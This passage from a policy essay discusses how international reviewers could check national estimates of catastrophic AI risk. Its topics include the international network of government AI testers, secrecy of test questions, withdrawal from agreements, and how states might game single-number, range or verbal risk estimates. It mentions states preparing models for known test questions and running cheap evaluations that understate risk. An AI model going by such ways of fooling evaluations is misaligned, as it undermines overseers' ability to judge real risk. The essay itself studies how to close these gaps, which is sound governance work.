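| m | How often a particular team broke the safeguards | How skilled and persistent real attackers will be |
| Reporting boundary | The computing at declared sites | The risk from exempt systems |

Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for technical rules. Even if inspectors prove that a model scored below a set level on a risk test, someone still has to judge whether a low score means low danger.

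Finke considers this problem for an agreement that limits AI development until the risk has fallen. Conditions that capture the risk accurately are generally harder to verify than the end of a fixed period. The parties could appoint a council of experts to estimate the likelihood of catastrophe, but a government might reject the answer because it weighs the dangers differently or is more or less cautious than the council. Finke suggests giving the council narrower questions instead. Reviewers of a national estimate could likewise rule on whether the testing was adequate, with N and a set to their default values.

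### The existing network of government testers

Governments already have a body with some of the necessary skills, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which published the 2024 outline of a shared method. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

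Members exchange methods and test models together. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and its *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another on AI agents, covering data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. In July 2026, the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will next work on more guidance, especially for agents.

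Neither that announcement nor the guide arranges for members to review one another's national work. The guide mainly covers tests of a model's capabilities that a computer can grade. It leaves out safeguard tests, studies of human uplift and the interpretation of results, so it would help reviewers with part of u and none of the other inputs. It also leaves open whether versions of a test that take fewer resources count as good practice, a choice that a state could exploit.

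The network could develop into a review body. Harack and colleagues mention peer certification, in which states send experts to inspect each other's compliance, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for anti-money-laundering rules. But the network's members do not claim to be neutral. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says the American member will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Members also may not give one another full access. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

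### Objections to strict review

The most obvious objection to foreign review is secrecy. Harack and colleagues give the example of reviewers who might use a test to spy, by checking whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) add that tests for chemical or biological dangers can expose security information, and that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built equipment. They still consider research on verification and shared protocols suitable for cooperation between rivals.

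Reviewers also need to keep their test questions secret, because a state that knows the questions can prepare its model for them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, therefore argue that outside evaluation has to protect the privacy of both sides, and they explore cryptography and special hardware as ways to do it. Until that technology is ready, reviewers could work inside the state's own buildings and leave with only the scores.

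Keeping questions secret only partly solves the problem of preparation. In a simulation of AI companies and their customers, Dave and colleagues found that hiding a test's questions and scoring weights brought most scores closer to how satisfied users were, but moved a few further away. They treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

States might also leave an agreement that reviews them strictly. Finke expects governments to want the option to withdraw because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and recommends four months' notice. That is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. If a review took as long as the EU's review of forest plans, about 18 months, a state that feared a bad result could leave before it was finished. The agreement could at least require reviewers to complete and publish any review that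 had begun.

Harack and colleagues suggest starting with lenient rules and tightening them over time. For example, third parties could do the early inspections and disclose their findings after a delay that gradually shortens. This may keep hesitant states in the arrangement, but nobody can be sure it would keep the important ones. The United States and China have not signed the Paris declaration. If the country with the most capable models left, the remaining members' estimates would cover only less dangerous models.

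AI arguably has no counterpart to sampling the air. The nearest equivalent is probably testing a model that anyone can use. A foreign university can buy access to a released model and test it without permission from the developer's government. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, so even close competitors can see some value in such testing. But outsiders can usually test a model only with its safeguards on, and they cannot test one that a company or an army keeps to itself. Satellite images and intelligence can reveal an undeclared data centre, but they seldom show how dangerous the model inside it is.

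Reviewers from a rival state may exaggerate a country's risk. Exaggeration is easier to control in claims about capabilities than in estimates of probabilities. A reviewer who claims that a model can write a working attack can be required to produce the full record of the test, which another team can then repeat. The second team should use fresh tasks in case the reviewer gave the model hints. The number of hostile groups cannot be demonstrated in this way, but if every country has the same default number, a rival cannot raise it for one country without producing evidence.

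Much of the correction in the example did not depend on capability tests. The defaults for N and a were enough to put the country over the limit, and a competent official could have applied them in an afternoon. Some governments will object that the reviewers lack the skill to challenge a leading company. That may be true of capability tests, and the network's guide acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources. But if officials apply the defaults, the few available experts can concentrate on the tests.

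The pace of AI is a more serious difficulty. Developers may release several new models during an 18-month review, a period in which forests change little. The testers' network published its first guide 20 months after it was founded, and that guide leaves detailed advice on agents for later. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, speakers at a July workshop described evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power available in real deployment. They also described benchmarks on which models have already overtaken the expert graders.

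Negotiators could put the principles in the agreement and let a technical body update the tests. They could also make each estimate expire when a much more capable model appears. Whenever the method changes, reviewers should run the old and new tests on the same model to separate the effect of better testing from a real rise in ability. Otherwise a state could use the change to lower its estimate, much as a generous technical correction can reduce a country's forest debit.

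### A range or a word instead of a number

States face pressure to game an estimate partly because it is a single number compared with a limit. A state could instead publish a range, which would also better reflect the uncertainty. In the example, the range would run from the officials' figure of 0.0006 to the panel's figure of 0.01, with the limit between them.

The method would then need a rule for which part of the range counts. If a state has to act when the top of its range exceeds 0.001, its officials will want a narrow range, such as 0.0003 to 0.0009. If only the bottom counts, they will want a very wide one. A state could therefore understate its risk by adjusting the width of its range. Reviewers could partly check the width by asking for 90% ranges on quantities they can observe within a year, such as losses from cybercrime. If the actual figures fall outside a state's ranges half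 the time, its ranges for catastrophes are probably too narrow as well.

Reporting a qualitative finding such as "low" or "moderate" removes the reward for slightly understating risk, at least for most countries. Suppose "low" means below 0.001 and "moderate" means 0.001 to 0.01. A country at 0.005 gains nothing by reporting 0.003, but one at 0.0012 gains a great deal by reporting 0.0009. Similarly, American counties close to a pollution limit showed the largest gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. Qualitative findings therefore concentrate gaming near the category boundaries, where reviewers can at least look for it.

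Verbal ratings also make a misleading estimate harder to check. If the officials had published only the word "low", nobody outside the government could have replaced N and a with defaults or seen that the safeguards would have to block 95% of attempts. A government could use the word in its public summary, but reviewers would still need the range, the four inputs and a rule, fixed beforehand, for comparing the range with the limit.
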